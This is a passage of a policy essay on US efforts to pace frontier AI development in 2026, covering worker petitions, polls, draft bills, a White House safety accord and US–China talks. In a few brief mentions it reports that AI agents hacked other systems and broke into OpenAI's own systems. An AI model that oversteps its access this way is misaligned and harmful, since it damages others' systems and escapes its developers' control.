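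The employees' statement of July 2026 made a more modest request, asking the US government to back international work on the tools and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request. The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) website now lists 1,386 signers, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. The loudest objections came in September, after Amodei called for an actual slowdown and not just the option of one.

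### What people think, and what they vote on

Nobody has shown that any of these appeals changed many minds. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, but many more people had also started using chatbots in that time, which may explain some of the rise. The Future of Life Institute published its 2025 statement together with a poll in which about two thirds of US adults said nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The pollsters finished their interviews before the statement came out, so they couldn't have measured its effect. To do that, they would have to show the statement to a random half of respondents and compare the two groups' answers.

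Recent polls add evidence on how worried people are about AI and how much that worry affects their votes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a national survey with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) compares fear of AI with voters' priorities. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (TPM) and *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cover opposition to data centres, one of several issues in the midterm elections.

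| Source | Who answered | What the pollsters asked, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right |
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May–June 2026 | Is AI likely to cause human extinction? | 27% likely |
| Jain | The same voters | Which two issues matter most to you? | 6% included AI |
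| TPM | 1,000 adults, August 2026 | Do you support or oppose data centres in your community? | 65% opposed |
| Nazzaro and Frazin | Midterm voters, November 2026 | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely. Some may feel they can't do anything about it. A truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) mentioned killer robots and then said he had no way to control what happened.

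Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates. In Labow's survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Respondents can also say that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, since they aren't asked whether they would accept slower medical progress, lower growth or a smaller lead over China in exchange for slowing it down.

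The poll questions differ, so the exit poll result may not mean that AI had become much more important to voters by November. An issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being among their top two, and a voter angry about electricity bills could call data centres crucial without worrying about superintelligence. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

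### From attention to draft laws

Effects on the political agenda are easier to see. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Within 24 hours at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, had responded directly to him by calling for legislation, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). His warning clearly prompted them to speak, although that summer's attacks by AI agents had probably made them more willing to listen.

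Public attention doesn't always lead to laws. After the warnings of 2023, Senate leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed-door forums on AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that the resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards, while several AI bills failed despite support from both parties. They partly blame the secrecy, which they had opposed at the time. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

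The bills of late 2026 are much more specific. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

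Only one of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, deals directly with speed. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

In July, employees at frontier AI companies asked for tools to pace AI, and by December legislators had drafted one. The employees probably made the idea more respectable, since politicians could cite the industry's own chief scientists. But Amodei's essay, Coxon's resignation, more hacking incidents and an election came in between, so we can't tell how much the July statement contributed.

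The SAFE draft may also come too late. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, about when Daniel Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, which might matter more.

Even if the bill passed, President Trump could veto it. Democrats would then need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, according to Lau and colleagues' count of the new Congress. The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor so far.

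### How Washington and Beijing answered

Trump rejected the September calls for a slowdown because he feared losing the lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He called the companies' fears a hoax and said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told companies that found their own models frightening to slow down and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. A company with a lead can slow down for a while, but the July signers worried about the pressure on companies not to do so alone.

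On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for frontier developers to monitor their models, check those controls internally, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding". But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

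The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire those auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies improve their models, though auditors could gather some of the evidence needed for such a limit later.

Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei had written in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so Chinese officials had some reason to suspect a plan to keep China behind. That warning may help persuade American politicians who distrust China, but it also makes it harder to get China to cooperate.

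The two governments kept talking anyway, and less than two weeks later Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

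US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi's agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions had nothing to do with competition over AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The talks could make it easier to negotiate a later agreement on the pace of AI development, but they don't slow either country now.

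### Has any of this moved a date?

There is no good evidence that a public appeal has delayed a capability. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 may have delayed it by about nine days by Gan's formula, but they followed break-ins by its own agents. Any larger effect would have to come through future laws or agreements.

An invented example shows what that might be worth. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a minimum-share rule by five percentage points, and the rule would lengthen the takeoff period by ten months. The expected delay is then:

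0.05 × 10 months = 0.5 months

That is about two weeks, which is more than OpenAI's pauses achieved, but the campaign's publicity could cancel the gain by bringing investment forward. In the earlier example of compute growth, bringing the whole investment boom forward by a month brings a later milestone forward by about 0.56 months. At that rate, bringing the boom forward by about 27 days would cancel the whole gain.

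### How advocacy can backfire

Warnings about AI have drawn people into building it. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funded and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet their early investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky helped create.

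This effect was probably largest when few investors had heard of the idea. With AI investment at about $900 billion a year, another open letter is unlikely to attract much more. Politicians may still react as those early investors did. A president who comes to believe in AI's power, but not in its danger, has more reason to race. On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term campaigners use for what they want to ban.

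Campaigning could also turn AI into a party issue. In Labow's survey, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. TPM's survey researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology. If Republicans come to see slowing AI as a Democratic cause, a bill's supporters will struggle to win the votes needed to override a veto.

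The partisan split is far from complete so far. Similar shares of both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, and Greg Abbott, a Republican, turned against new data centres in Texas as opposition grew. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that groups that support AI struggled to turn their campaign spending into victories, so industry money may not do much to deter other Republicans from following Abbott.

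A movement can also win measures too poorly targeted to help. Voters approved 40 of 41 local measures against data centres in November, but developers may build elsewhere. In December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. AP reports that it is modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

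A total halt is easy to explain to voters, but legislators would have to define the frontier and decide what would allow work to resume. The nuclear freeze campaign never won a freeze, though some historians think it pushed President Reagan towards arms control. Irreplaceable could similarly help a milder bill like SAFE by making it look like a compromise.

### What might create enough political will

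Warnings of catastrophe are the most direct route, because they are about the frontier itself. Coxon's resignation shows that they can influence politicians within a day. In Fakti.bg's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*, Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, says interest in Congress in banning AI that improves itself has risen sharply in recent months. Leahy benefits from saying so, but the SAFE draft supports his claim. This route is weakened because most voters who expect catastrophe don't make it a priority.

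Job losses would affect people more directly, and about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll already wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. But politicians can help workers without slowing AI. Fakti.bg reports that Senator Mark Kelly wants to tax leading AI companies to pay for retraining and higher unemployment benefits, and Senator Ruben Gallego wants a similar tax to fund public jobs. Either tax would leave the companies with somewhat less to spend on research, but it would also give the government a financial interest in their growth.

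Everyday harms have probably influenced more votes so far than fear of catastrophe. When TPM's researchers asked people why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Congress can respond to most of these complaints without affecting frontier research. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from data-centre costs and change the federal permit process, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

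A visible accident could make the danger concrete for people who ignore forecasts. The signatories of the White House accord promised to prevent models from hacking other systems, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that three of them had recently disclosed roughly similar incidents. But attacks don't always persuade people that AI should slow down. Bessent argued that because Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, American companies needed to keep their lead.

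The effect of an accident may therefore depend largely on which explanation and which bill are ready when it happens. Campaigners can prepare both, and they can connect frontier AI to problems voters already care about. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan in November, made that connection by centring his campaign on opposing local data centres while also calling for a pause in AI development.
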